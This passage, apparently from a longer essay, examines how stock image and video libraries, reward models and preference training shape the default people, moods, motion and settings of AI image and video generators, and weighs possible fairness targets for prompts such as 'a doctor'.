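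Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that reward scores for men and women in different jobs tended to follow the share of women in those jobs in American employment statistics. A picture of a female engineer would therefore score lower than an equally good picture of a male engineer. Preference training could then make more of the generated engineers male, even while it makes more of the generated faces overall female.

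The effect of preference training is harder to isolate in finished products. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), 60 social media users judged 1,200 generated pictures and found lighter skin in 86.5 per cent and younger people in 74 per cent. These results could reflect the training pictures as much as later tuning. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, pictures of women made with unflattering prompts matched their prompts best, so the tested models could still follow such requests.

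### Why plain, dark and sad pictures score lower

The stock look also includes clean light and cheerful people, and reward models favour both. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for something unattractive, such as poor lighting, smudged shapes or a bleak mood. They generated one picture from each version and used reward models to judge which of the two better fitted the rewritten prompt. HPSv3 picked the right picture only 38 per cent of the time, which is below chance, while the older HPSv2.1 managed 57 per cent and PickScore 85 per cent. CLIP, which has no preference training, got 91 per cent right, so the prompts were not too difficult for a small model.

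They ran a similar test for emotions. Using Google's image model Nano Banana, they made pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt called for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture higher in only 19 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for fear and 44 per cent for sadness. BLIP, a model that matches pictures to text and has no preference training, scored the correct picture higher in 96, 79 and 95 per cent of cases.

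This bias can show up in generated images. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX with extra training on rewards from HPSv2.1 and CLIP. It scored 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how clearly a face showed the emotion in the prompt. The ordinary version of FLUX scored 0.50 for happy faces and 0.51 for angry ones. Stock libraries are full of smiling people, but a smile in a generated picture could also come from a reward model that gives every other expression a lower score.

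HPSv3 penalised real photographs too. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects, and had a model generate a clean picture of each subject. Even when the prompt described the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. This may be partly because its developers kept only training pairs on which raters agreed almost completely, which would remove most of the cases where some people liked the more unusual picture.

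Guo and colleagues object mainly to models that ignore explicit requests, and accept that a system may reasonably follow general taste by default. Someone who types only "engineer" may well be happy with a clear, bright picture, but its lighting and mood then follow majority taste.

### FLUX.1 Krea and the "AI look"

Some developers also blame later training for the look of generated pictures. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents a version of FLUX that the company made with the start-up Krea AI to avoid the oversaturated "AI look". Krea (2025) released the model's weights on 31 July 2025. *Krea Releases Open Weights for FLUX.1 to Address AI Image Generation Challenges*, a summary of Krea's announcement by vmatsiiako, lists blurry backgrounds and waxy textures among the signs of this look. It also quotes the warning, credited to Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good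 measure once it becomes a target.

According to Guo and colleagues, the Krea team found systematic biases in popular aesthetic reward models and argued that averaging people's tastes leads to a compromise that satisfies nobody. The team instead deliberately narrowed its model's range towards its own taste. *FLUX 1 Krea*, a third-party account, explains that this required a "raw" model that could still produce a wide variety of pictures. Many public models had already been trained too far past that stage, so Black Forest Labs supplied an earlier version of FLUX.

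This offers another explanation for the blurred backgrounds that Gutflaish and colleagues found in FLUX. They suggested that the blur arises because captions seldom mention depth of field, while Krea's account implies that later training could have made it more common. Both could be true. Krea and Black Forest Labs have a commercial interest in presenting their own model as the solution, but tests by Guo and colleagues give them some support. FLUX.1 Krea followed prompts for an unattractive picture more closely than the two other versions of FLUX. Its HPSv3 score fell by 4.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary version and 1.1 for DanceFlux.

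Comparing a model before and after its later training would be more informative. Krea has since trained its own model, Krea 2, and released the base version separately from a faster one called Turbo. Anyone can now give both versions the prompt "engineer" and count the smiles and blurred backgrounds, although the comparison would also include the effects of making the model faster.

Later training can also introduce defaults without a reward model. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 public models with prompts for 100 random objects. Their measures of bias include objects the prompt didn't mention, such as a tree added to a picture of an apple. By these measures, models fine-tuned for a particular art style were more biased than general-purpose models, which had become less biased over time.

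### How much of this comes from stock libraries?

Very little of what the ratings add can be traced to stock libraries. The raters for LAION's predictor were contest photographers and AI enthusiasts, and the raters for HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic compared generated pictures. A few stock pictures may have been among the LAION images that volunteers rated for their logos, or among the real photographs used to train HPSv3, but no source gives a number.

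Stock could have a larger effect through the generated pictures that make up about a third of the predictor's training set. These came from early Stable Diffusion, which was trained partly on stock. Raters can only choose between pictures that a model has generated, so if every picture for "teamwork" shows stacked hands, their choices will determine the lighting and the faces but won't replace the stacked hands with another image of teamwork.

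The ratings and the libraries favour some of the same things. Mandiberg found mostly young people, smiling faces and more women than men in stock pictures, and tuning with HPSv2.1 moves models in the same direction. This doesn't mean one caused the other. In the 1970s, psychologists described a tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities, and it may affect both a customer choosing a picture for an advertisement and a volunteer choosing between two generated faces. If so, preference training would push even a model that had never seen a stock picture toward the stock look.

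The two effects may also differ greatly in size. In the earlier invented example, a stock share of 6.5 per cent moved the proportion of male engineers by 1.3 percentage points. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, tuning with HPSv2.1 lowered the proportion of men by 29 points. The generator had acquired a heavily male default before that tuning, even though the stock footage used to train such models showed slightly more women than men. The two figures can't be compared as a ratio, since one is invented and concerns images while the other was measured in videos, but the choice of reward model could clearly matter more than whether a developer licenses a library.

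A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could compare the scores that LAION's predictor, HPSv3 and PickScore give to stock and non-stock photographs of the same subjects, such as engineers at work. They could also calculate the PMI of each stock library's domain in the LAION data, as Taylor and colleagues did for words in captions. The value would be positive if the filter increases that library's share of the training set and negative if it reduces that share.

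## What does stock footage teach video models?

Stock pictures made up only about 6.5 per cent of the Stable Diffusion sample that Baio and Willison counted, but WebVid, one of the best-known public datasets for video models, came entirely from a single stock library. Any influence of stock should therefore be easier to see in video. Video also has attributes that still pictures lack, such as how fast people move and whether the camera follows them.

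### Ten million previews from Shutterstock

Bain, Nagrani and colleagues introduced WebVid-2M, a set of 2.5 million captioned video clips, in *Frozen in Time* (2021). They wanted to train a model that finds videos matching a text, not one that generates videos. The clips average 18 seconds and the captions 12 words. The researchers described the clips only as scraped from the web.

A larger version, WebVid-10M, followed. Willison (2022), in *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, loaded the dataset's list of 10,727,582 clips into a database and found that every address led to Shutterstock. The files are the free, watermarked previews that customers see before they buy. If these clips are as long on average as those in the smaller set, they total about 54,000 hours.

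Meta used WebVid-10M to train Make-A-Video, an early text-to-video system, along with ten million clips from a dataset that Microsoft had collected from YouTube. It used the footage without captions, so Make-A-Video learned what things are called from LAION's captioned images and how they move from the clips. The parts that generate a sequence of frames and add frames in between learned from WebVid alone, so their stock share λ was 1. Shutterstock could have influenced this model through its choice of footage, but not through its captions.

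Meta's researchers had removed still images whose estimated chance of having a watermark was above 50 per cent, yet they trained on ten million watermarked clips. A model trained on such clips would probably reproduce Shutterstock's watermark, as Stable Diffusion reproduced Getty's. Bain's project page, *WebVid Dataset* (m-bain, 2021), mentions the watermarks only as a possible problem for models that analyse video.

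Shutterstock eventually sent Bain a cease-and-desist request, and he has not distributed the addresses and captions since 23 February 2024. By then the dataset had already had much of its influence. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among three datasets that drove recent advances in video generation.

For *Animated Stickers* (2024), Meta trained on 35 million Shutterstock videos, more than three times as many as in the stock-footage dataset WebVid-10M. It also trained a captioning model on Shutterstock's pictures and videos and used it to caption clips from other sources. Stock captions may have influenced GPT-4.1 in a similar way, but this is only a guess.

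### What a stock clip leaves open

Stock videographers sell clips for other people's films. A customer might want five seconds of an engineer walking through a factory, to run under a voice-over. A single shot with a smoothly moving camera is easy to use, as is an action that can start or stop anywhere. Dialogue would compete with the voice-over, and slow motion makes a brief gesture last longer. These commercial needs are reasons to expect such features in stock footage, but nobody appears to have counted how common each one is in WebVid.

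| Likely feature of stock clips | Default it would predict | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slow motion | People and objects move too slowly | Raters prefer clips with little motion |
| Smooth camera movement | The camera drifts without being asked to | Filters remove shaky footage |
| Actors performing for the camera | An engineer studies a tablet without using it | Raters prefer tidy, attractive scenes |
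| One short shot with no story | Nothing has changed by the end | Models make more errors in eventful scenes |

Stock clips are typically shorter than ordinary online videos. In the LAION-BVD dataset, 97.1 per cent of the videos come from YouTube. Their median length is 3.5 minutes, and the largest categories are personal videos, music and entertainment. Developers usually split long videos into short clips for training, but a clip from the middle of a family video can still show an interruption or a mistake that a stock videographer would have removed.

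Captions also matter because a model can connect words with motion only if the captions describe that motion. Bain and colleagues print four example captions. Three identify the person as a woman, and one of these ends with "crime prevention", which a customer might search for. None mentions the speed of the action or any camera movement. Willison quotes a caption that names the camera used to film a senior couple on a sailboat but doesn't describe what the camera does. *CogVideoX* (2024) criticises the captions in WebVid and similar datasets as very short and incomplete.

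Slow motion may be an exception, because customers search for it, which gives contributors a reason to mention it. Suppose that 20 per cent of clips are in slow motion and that contributors label 80 per cent of those "slow motion". By the same arithmetic as for "female mechanic", slow clips then make up only 4.8 per cent of the clips without that label, so a prompt that doesn't mention speed should usually produce normal motion.

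Recaptioning could undo this. CogVideoX's developers generated captions for individual frames and had a language model combine them with a short description of the clip. A single frame seldom shows how fast someone is moving. If the new captions never mention speed, all the slow clips become unmarked, and their share of unmarked clips rises from 4.8 back to 20 per cent in this invented example.

### Generated videos seem to run slow

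Playback speed is the best-measured property. *The Pulse of Motion* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained to estimate, from the motion in a video, the frame rate at which a camera would have recorded it. If a file plays at 24 frames per second but its motion would look natural at 36, the action runs at two-thirds of its real speed.

Researchers gave 16 video models 100 prompts that called for movement but didn't mention speed. They estimated that every model's videos ran too slowly on average. The table shows seven of the results, with the speed calculated from the two frame rates.

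| Model | Frames per second in the file | Estimated natural rate | Speed of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, smaller version | 24 | 26.3 | 91% |
| Sora 2 | 30 | 36.2 | 83% |
| Kling o3 | 24 | 30.0 | 80% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 24 | 35.8 | 67% |
| LTX-2 | 25 | 39.8 | 63% |
| LTX-Video | 24 | 46.5 | 52% |
| InfinityStar, 10-second clips | 16 | 36.2 | 44% |

Part of this result may come from the measuring tool. The real clips in Gao and colleagues' test set averaged 38.8 frames per second, so a tool that defaulted to a typical value for ambiguous clips would make most generated videos look slow. The tool's average error on those real clips was 9 per cent. But when Wu, Luo and colleagues tried it on their test videos, its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 3.3, compared with 1.6 for a human expert. They study much slower footage than the tool was designed for, which probably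 explains some of the gap.

Viewers' choices suggest that the slowness is real. Gao and colleagues showed more than 15 people the original videos alongside versions played at the estimated natural speed. Across 1,490 comparisons, they clearly preferred the corrected versions.

It is much less certain that stock footage causes this slowness. Gao and colleagues blame datasets that mix slow motion, normal footage and time-lapse without giving the model each clip's speed. That explains why the speed of generated videos varies, but not why they are too slow on average, since time-lapse should make some of them too fast. Wu, Luo and colleagues describe WebVid as mostly standard-speed footage, which is evidence against slow-motion stock being the main cause. But they don't give the share of slow clips.

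Gao and colleagues suggest that LTX-Video's slow motion may come mainly from the frame rate saved in the file. Its speed was unusually steady within each clip, and playing the videos at about 46.5 frames per second instead of 24 might largely fix them. LTX-Video may therefore be weak evidence for the stock explanation, even though its maker, the Israeli company Lightricks, licenses footage from Shutterstock and only InfinityStar was slower. The later model described in *LTX-2* (2026), trained on part of the same data, came closer to natural speed.

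### Raters and filters also affect motion

Preference training can reduce the motion in generated videos without any change to the footage a model learns from. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of five-second videos generated from the same prompt. People often preferred the one with less motion because it had fewer visible errors, such as distorted limbs. After the researchers trained the generator on these choices, its score for the amount of motion fell from 84.9 to 72.6 on 419 prompts, most of them about people in action, and from 83.3 to 80.3 on another 128 prompts.

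The researchers then made both videos in each pair from the same real clip, so that the two had similar motion, and asked people to judge them one second at a time. A generator trained on those choices scored 84.7 and 85.4 for how much moves in a video. The starting model was the same, so the way the researchers collected preferences must have caused most of the earlier fall in this score. The score doesn't measure playback speed, but a preference for calm clips could plausibly also encourage slow motion.

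Wu, Kag and colleagues add that video models handle slow scenes better than fast ones. A model may therefore produce calm videos partly because it generates fast movement poorly. That would happen whether it was trained on clips of running from Shutterstock or from YouTube.

Developers also filter footage by its motion. For *Stable Video Diffusion* (2023), Stability AI removed the most static quarter of its clips. Versions trained on unfiltered clips followed prompts better, but the company cared more about visual quality. Lightricks also removed clips with little motion, according to *LTX-Video* (2025). These filters probably discard many stock clips in which almost nothing happens.

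Other filters keep the kind of footage a stock customer would want. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) describes one that detects camera jitter. Removing shaky clips would make smooth camera movement more common, even in a dataset with no stock footage. The developers also added a motion score to each caption and prompt, so users can request more or less movement. If a user doesn't choose a score, the amount of movement depends on the one the software supplies.

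Newer captions also describe the camera. One of LTX-Video's sample captions describes a Dalmatian jumping from a window ledge and says the camera stays still. The captions for LTX-2 cover camera movement, lighting, speech and background sound. This should make it easier to ask for a fixed camera, but it is still unclear what the model does when a prompt doesn't mention the camera.

Only impressions support the idea that stock footage teaches video models to use drifting cameras, posed action and scenes in which nothing changes. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of otherwise identical video models trained with and without stock footage.

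### Video models trained on licensed footage

The newest models from companies that license footage are also trained on more than stock. Adobe released Firefly Video Model 2 in the European Union on 20 August 2026. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* for the model lists stock footage, other licensed material, newly filmed clips and synthetic data. Some of the synthetic data came from Firefly Image Model 5, so the video model may have inherited some of the image model's defaults.

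Adobe reports between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video, plus more than a billion images, but doesn't say how much of the video is stock. A collection the size of WebVid-10M would be more than five times the lower figure but about a twentieth of the upper one. The disclosure rules out crawled footage as a source, but it is too broad for estimating the stock share λ.

Adobe had already started buying footage in 2024. Bloomberg's *Adobe Is Buying Videos for $3 Per Minute to Build AI Model* (2024) reported that Adobe offered contributors $120 for videos of people walking or expressing emotions such as joy and anger. ZDNET's *Adobe is buying videos to train its new AI tool* adds running, exercising, using a phone, and simple shots of hands, feet, eyes and ears. The $120 covered 40 to 45 minutes of video. According to PYMNTS, Adobe wanted to fill gaps in its own stock library.

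A stock library almost certainly has videos of people using phones already. Adobe may have wanted less polished versions, a wider range of movements or more examples, but it is unclear from the reports which. The request suggests that footage made for advertisers was not enough to teach a model how people ordinarily move. Buying the additional footage need not be expensive, since 1,000 hours at $3 a minute would cost $180,000.

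Lightricks announced its agreement with Shutterstock in December 2024. The press release describes a "research license", which lets a developer train on Shutterstock's footage before paying for a full commercial licence (Lightricks, 2024). Lightricks had released the first version of LTX-Video a month earlier, so that version may have been trained on little or none of the footage covered by the agreement.

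AI News' *Open source AI video from Lightricks offers 4K sound and faster rendering* reports that a later version of LTX-Video, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on licensed Getty and Shutterstock data. Some of its training data may not have been licensed, however. Lightricks' researchers describe publicly available data "supplemented with licensed material" in their paper on LTX-Video, and the European Open Source AI Index found no datasheet for the model. For LTX-2, the researchers kept only clips with informative sound. That probably reduced the share of stock footage, because a clip meant to run under a voice-over needs little sound of its own.

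Moonvalley's model Marey shows that licensed training footage needn't come from stock libraries. ETCentric's *Moonvalley and Asteria Unveil Cinematic GenVid Model Marey* (2025) reports that the company used only material it owned or had licensed, and that its partner Asteria has a large documentary library. Moonvalley also licensed footage directly from creators, according to VentureBeat. Documentaries contain interviews, handheld shots and unstaged events, so a model trained on them could have quite different defaults from one trained on Shutterstock footage.

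SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that using only licensed sources reduces the variety of the data. Moonvalley's chief executive, Talukdar, replied that Marey was still at least as good as existing models. But a model can make excellent videos while showing a narrow range of people and places.

### Who appears in generated video

The most detailed public audit of people in generated video is WIRED's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), for which reporters gave Sora 25 short prompts and generated ten videos with each. None of the pilots were women. The chief executives, professors, political leaders and religious leaders were all men, while the flight attendants, nurses, receptionists and childcare workers were all women.

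Ten videos are enough to show a strong tendency but not to measure it precisely. If a quarter of Sora's pilots were women, a set of ten would still have about a 6 per cent chance of including no women. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the same pattern across so many occupations.

Redondo-Arolas and colleagues found that stock photographs overrepresented women and showed no visible disability, and some results for video models are similar. For the prompt "A person smiling", nine of the ten videos showed women, and the tenth person's gender was unclear. In Sora's videos from open-ended prompts, people were slim or athletic and had no visible disability. In the videos about jobs, half of the women smiled and none of the men did.

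Sora also had trouble when the prompt did specify a trait. Seven of the ten videos for "A fat person running" showed people who clearly weren't fat. All ten disabled people were in wheelchairs, and none was moving. When asked for a white person running, Sora produced four videos of a Black runner in white clothes. A shortage of suitable training clips could explain the first two results, but in the last, Sora seems instead to have applied "white" to the clothes rather than the person.

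The settings were repetitive too. Every chief executive wore a suit without a tie in a high-rise office. Eight of the ten gay couples were at home, often cuddling on a couch, while nine of the straight couples were in a park. Several researchers told WIRED that the videos looked like stock images, and William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University compared them to a "pharmaceutical commercial". The researchers suggested that Sora had learned from a lot of stock footage or had acquired the style in later training. The resemblance remains an impression, because nobody compared the videos with actual stock clips.

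Documentary magazine reports that OpenAI has not disclosed Sora's training data and that sources point to YouTube and video games. Gould lists OpenAI among Shutterstock's partners, so Sora may also have learned from stock footage. OpenAI told WIRED that it researches how to reduce bias by changing training data and users' prompts, so debiasing could have affected some of the results. For example, half of the male political leaders had darker skin, while almost all the couples appeared to be white.

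A 2025 audit, *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, also found that Sora associated particular jobs and behaviour with men or women, and attributed this to prejudices in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but the output alone can't establish it, because Cai and colleagues showed that preference training can also change who appears.

Later models still have the problem, according to the *AI Diversity Report*, in which the video-editing company Kapwing examined output from Veo 3, Sora 2, Kling and Hailuo. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for Firefly's video model, Marey or LTX-2, whose makers have disclosed at least some of their sources.

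## Is an archive's influence a value specification or only a bias?

Researchers usually call a skew in a model's pictures a bias. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reserve "bias" for a measured difference, such as women making up only 10 per cent of the engineers a model depicts. They use "fairness" for a standard that the model ought to meet. Stock libraries could both change the measured differences and supply a standard that developers use to judge pictures.

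The strong claim about stock libraries concerns the standard. It holds that a choice somebody made in order to sell pictures has become a rule for what a model should show, although nobody chose it as one. To fit that description, a choice has to pass four tests:

1. *Purpose.* The people who made the choice wanted something else, such as sales or legal safety.
2. *Silence.* The choice settles what a model shows when the prompt leaves a detail open.
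3. *Quality.* Developers, or their scoring models, later treat the results of the choice as a sign of a good picture.
4. *Review.* Nobody examined the choice as a rule about what models should show.

An ordinary bias can pass the tests of purpose, silence and review. It makes one kind of picture normal, which is enough for an implicit value specification in the broad sense. The quality test is stricter, because a bias passes it only if the normal picture has also become the preferred one.

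Hutchinson and colleagues describe a case of this that doesn't involve stock libraries. The developers of XMC-GAN, an early image model, wanted it to produce clear, photo-realistic scenes but didn't explain why. Hutchinson and colleagues think the goal came at least partly from the data, since the developers trained and tested the model on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs from Flickr. A convenient source of photographs thus helped make photo-realism the standard for a good picture.

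### Testing four stock practices

The table applies the tests to four practices of the stock business.

| Practice | Purpose | Silence | Quality | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption rules | Pass | Probable pass | Fail | Pass |
| Model releases | Pass | Not measured | Fail | Fail |
| Few unhappy or untidy scenes | Pass | Probable pass | Pass | Pass |
| Technical acceptance standards | Pass | Probable pass | Pass | Fail |

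Libraries wrote their caption rules to help customers find pictures. Leaving gender out of some captions probably affects what a model draws, although the evidence comes from web captions in general. The libraries have reviewed their wording for respect towards the people shown, but there is no sign that anyone considered how a missing word would affect an image model. The rules can therefore help determine what is normal in a model's output, but they clearly fail the quality test, because developers consider the original captions so poor that they now routinely replace them.

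Model releases, the consent forms signed by people in photos, exist for legal protection. By excluding unwilling passers-by, they may make generated people look more posed, though nobody has measured this. Getty and Adobe advertise their generators as "commercially safe", but this refers to legal risk, not how the pictures look. The industry adopted the consent requirement openly and could defend it, but its side effect on who appears in the pictures has not been reviewed.

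The scarcity of unhappy and untidy scenes comes closest to supporting the strong claim. No library bans sad pictures, and one of the more popular free stock pictures shows a man holding his head in front of a laptop. But cheerful, tidy scenes suit more customers. Reward models tend to favour them too, and HPSv3 did so even when the prompt called for anger. Probably no one would have approved this preference as a rule. Adobe and Krea have since criticised parts of the polished look, so the preference may soon come under review.

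The people whose ratings trained the reward models weren't buying stock pictures, so the libraries may be only one source of this standard.

Technical standards also fail to support the strong claim, but for a different reason. Developers deliberately filter out much the same faults as stock reviewers do, and they describe this filtering in their papers. A developer who removes blurred pictures has decided that the model should produce sharp ones. It is more doubtful that anyone also meant to favour bright offices over dim workshops, so that side effect fits the strong claim better than the standard itself does.

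### Objections and replies

A model that matches the distribution of its training pictures doesn't seem to have a goal. It draws a smiling engineer because such pictures were common, and would draw a frowning one if those had been common instead. One reply is that matching is a choice developers make. Katirai and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model to produce a picture resembling the one originally paired with the text, and that this objective tends to leave out other concerns, such as fairness.

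A mathematical reply comes from Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They analyse a loop in which a model generates several pictures, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The chance of picking a picture x rises with its appeal, r(x). If the person has many pictures to choose from, one round turns the model's distribution p(x) into

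p(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E[exp(r)] is the average of exp(r) over the old model's pictures. This is the earlier formula for preference training with β equal to 1, and t rounds have the same effect as preference training with β equal to 1/t. Yet no model in the loop ever sees the appeal scores. Each one only matches its training data.

Suppose half of a model's pictures show tidy rooms, and a tidy room is three times as likely to be picked as an untidy one. Tidy rooms make up 75 per cent of the pictures after one round of picking, 90 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three.

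The proof concerns repeated selection from a model's own output, whereas a stock library selects photographs, which developers then mix with other pictures. But if photographers and customers choose in a similar way, a model that only matches the library is matching data already skewed by their preferences. The objection does show that the term "alignment target" can mislead, because if a developer replaced the smiling pictures, matching the new data would not by itself restore the smiles.

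Users can override many defaults by writing a more detailed prompt, but they first have to notice the default and know how to change it. *How Does AI Represent Social Concepts?* (2025), a study of how image generators depict care, found that careful prompting might reduce some biases but takes specialised skills and knowledge.

Overrides also do not work equally well for everyone. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) compared ways of evening out skin tones in Realistic Vision, a model from the Stable Diffusion family, with the aim of showing light, medium and dark skin in a third of the pictures each. EntiGen, a method that varies the prompt, instead produced dark skin in 77.9 per cent of pictures of high-status occupations and 92.9 per cent of pictures of low-status ones. The unaltered model had shown dark skin in a little under half of the low-status pictures, so EntiGen made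 that skew much worse.

Nizam and Davis attribute this to captions, which often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so prompting for light skin has little effect. They didn't test this explanation on training data, but it is plausible given how people caption images.

A more damaging objection is that stock is not special, because every dataset has defaults and a developer who avoided stock entirely would still end up with some. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared neutral faces from eight Western and Chinese models with estimates of the world's population by gender, race and age. It found significant differences in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with the exception being gender in the Chinese model Wan2.1.

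This doesn't make any particular default neutral, but it weakens the case against stock. Stock adds a skew only where it differs from the rest of the training data. Photographers stage stock pictures for buyers, which is a good reason to expect a distinct effect but doesn't measure one.

Defenders of licensed data can add that a curated library is easier to inspect and correct than a scrape. A library knows who supplied each picture, holds the releases and keywords, and can commission what is missing, as Adobe did when it paid contributors to film ordinary movements. Nobody can do that for billions of pictures from the web. But these advantages belong mainly to the library's owner. Outsiders have learned far more about the data behind Stable Diffusion than about the data behind Firefly, because LAION published its list. A developer chooses separately whether to license its data, which makes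 it easier to correct, and whether to publish it, which makes it easier to check.

### How written rules differ

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those above instructions from users. It also marks some behaviours as defaults that users can change. People who object to a published rule can quote it and argue against it, but those who dislike how a model draws engineers have no written rule to quote, and may not know whether to complain to the photographer, the library or the developer.

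People can still object to an unwritten default, but mostly as customers. Meyer writes that when Midjourney adopted its stock-photo look in version 5, it also began to show more ethnic variety for prompts such as "family". Version 5.1 made whiteness the norm again, and Meyer infers that users had disliked the change. If so, customers determined which families the model showed by default, and people who weren't customers had no say.

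Written rules can also settle conflicts in advance. When conventions in training data conflict, the result depends on how common each one is and how strongly later steps amplify it. When Firefly produced a mixed group in response to a request for an old white man, customers couldn't tell whether the product was broken or working as intended. A published rule that the user's explicit words outrank any adjustment for variety would have made clear that this was an error.

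A written rule can still be too vague to enforce. Smith and colleagues distinguish a target, such as equal numbers of men and women, from a threshold for how far a model may miss that target before it fails. They found that most research sets a target without a threshold or only reports a skew, and that researchers rarely defend their targets. Stock conventions have neither a target nor a threshold, so no test result could show that a model had violated them.

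*INFELM* (2025), a method for testing image models, sets both a target and a tolerance. It assumes that all groups should appear equally often, and counts a model as biased if a group's share misses the target by more than a fifth of that target. With two genders, women would have to make up between 40 and 60 per cent of the people shown. The rule also needs a sample size, because a model that drew men and women with equal probability would still fail about one test in eight if each test used 50 pictures.

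Taylor and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should describe what a quality score measures instead of treating it as a general standard of beauty. In their view, LAION's aesthetic predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism. Labeled that way, it could still be useful, and an artist who prefers abstract pictures would know to ignore it.

### Which default is right for "a doctor"?

In Realistic Vision's pictures of ten high-status occupations, including doctors, 69 per cent of the people had the second-lightest of six skin types, and fewer than 2 per cent had either of the two darkest. Nizam and Davis don't say what the right mix would be. Their software lets the user choose a target mix, records it and checks the pictures against it. There are at least five serious candidates for that target.

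Statistics on today's workforce provide an outside standard that anyone can check. In one of Nizam and Davis's examples, a language model proposed that 55.2 per cent of doctors should be White, 19.7 per cent Asian, 5.8 per cent Black and 19.3 per cent from other groups. Image models' outputs are often far from such figures. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of American workforce statistics.

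The main drawback is that the pictures repeat today's inequalities as if they were part of what a doctor is. Nizam and Davis recognised a version of this problem when they refused to use arrest statistics as a target for "a person suspected of a crime", because those statistics partly reflect how the police operate. A similar objection applies to the figures for doctors if unequal access to medical schools has shaped them.

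Matching employment statistics may not satisfy viewers. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared pictures from five image models with German employment figures and asked people to judge the pictures. The usual measures of bias agreed only partly with those judgements.

A model could base its defaults on the user's region, since many details have no sensible worldwide answer. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of a woman eating breakfast beside her pet, where both the breakfast and the pet depend on the culture. A clinic in Osaka that asks for a doctor probably wants one who would look at home there. But the picture isn't always meant for the place where the user is. Firefly's customers, for example, got images of offices with the Alps in the windows. A regional default also shows members of local minorities mostly people unlike themselves.

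An equal split doesn't depend on unequal statistics, and there is some evidence that it affects viewers. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports experiments in which participants looked at six generated pictures and then answered a general question. In one condition all six pictures showed men, and in another half showed women. On all four questions tested, people who had seen the more inclusive pictures gave less biased answers than people who had seen none. It made no significant difference whether the researchers said the pictures came from AI or from an artist. However, participants answered right after looking, so this doesn't show that the effect lasts.

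The result of an equal split depends on how the groups are defined. With four ethnic groups, each gets 25 per cent. If one is divided in two, each of the five groups gets 20 per cent, so the two halves together get 40 per cent. Smith and colleagues add that a model can reach an even split and still serve one group badly. For instance, it might show as many women doctors as men but draw the women less well.

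Hutchinson and colleagues suggest returning several different pictures, an approach they call "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out". The user can then see what the prompt left open and choose. This avoids presenting one kind of doctor as the answer, but somebody must decide which differences count as variety. A set with four ethnicities could still consist entirely of slim, smiling people in white coats.

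Users' choices could also undo the variety over time. Ferbach and colleagues describe JourneyDB, a dataset of Midjourney pictures. Midjourney offers four pictures, the user enlarges one, and only the enlarged pictures enter the dataset. In their proof, a model trained repeatedly on only such picks ends up producing only the most appealing pictures.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that the outcome changes when people have different tastes. In their analysis, a share q of the selections follows one preference and the rest follow another. Let κ measure how much each preference also rewards the other side's favourites, from 0 for hardly at all to 1 for just as much. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of pictures that suit the first preference eventually stays between

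(q − κ) / (1 − κ) and q / (1 − κ)

If 30 per cent of the selections follow the first preference and κ is 0.1, its favourites keep between 22 and 33 per cent of the output. If κ is 0.3 or more, the guarantee no longer holds and the minority taste could disappear from the output. The mathematics doesn't determine what q should be. It could reflect how many users hold each preference, or a decision about how much influence each group deserves.

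One option is to ask the user, who usually knows best what the picture is for. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes prototypes that ask questions when a prompt is unclear. They also display their assumptions in a "belief graph" that the user can edit, so someone who requests a picture of a doctor could see that the doctor will be a man before the picture is generated.

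Asking users what they want takes their time. A picture of a doctor contains dozens of unstated details, and few people would answer a question about each. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) presents a way to train assistants to ask useful questions when interaction is limited. It also describes another system, A-MPQC, which switches between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions because some take more effort to answer than others. Any detail that a system doesn't ask about still needs a default.

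Hahn and colleagues tested their prototypes with a simulated user who had a particular picture in mind. A real person who types "a doctor" may have no view about the doctor's skin tone until asked, and may find the question odd. They could also give an answer that a developer doesn't want to carry out. Nizam and Davis warn that people could use targets they choose themselves to exclude a group.

For a product that returns several pictures at once, a varied set seems the best default for "a doctor", because it lets the user choose and takes little of their time. A product that returns a single picture can't show a range, so its developer still has to decide how often the doctor will be a woman, and whether to base that on the workforce, the region or equal shares.

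## How can a developer find and change the defaults an archive has set?

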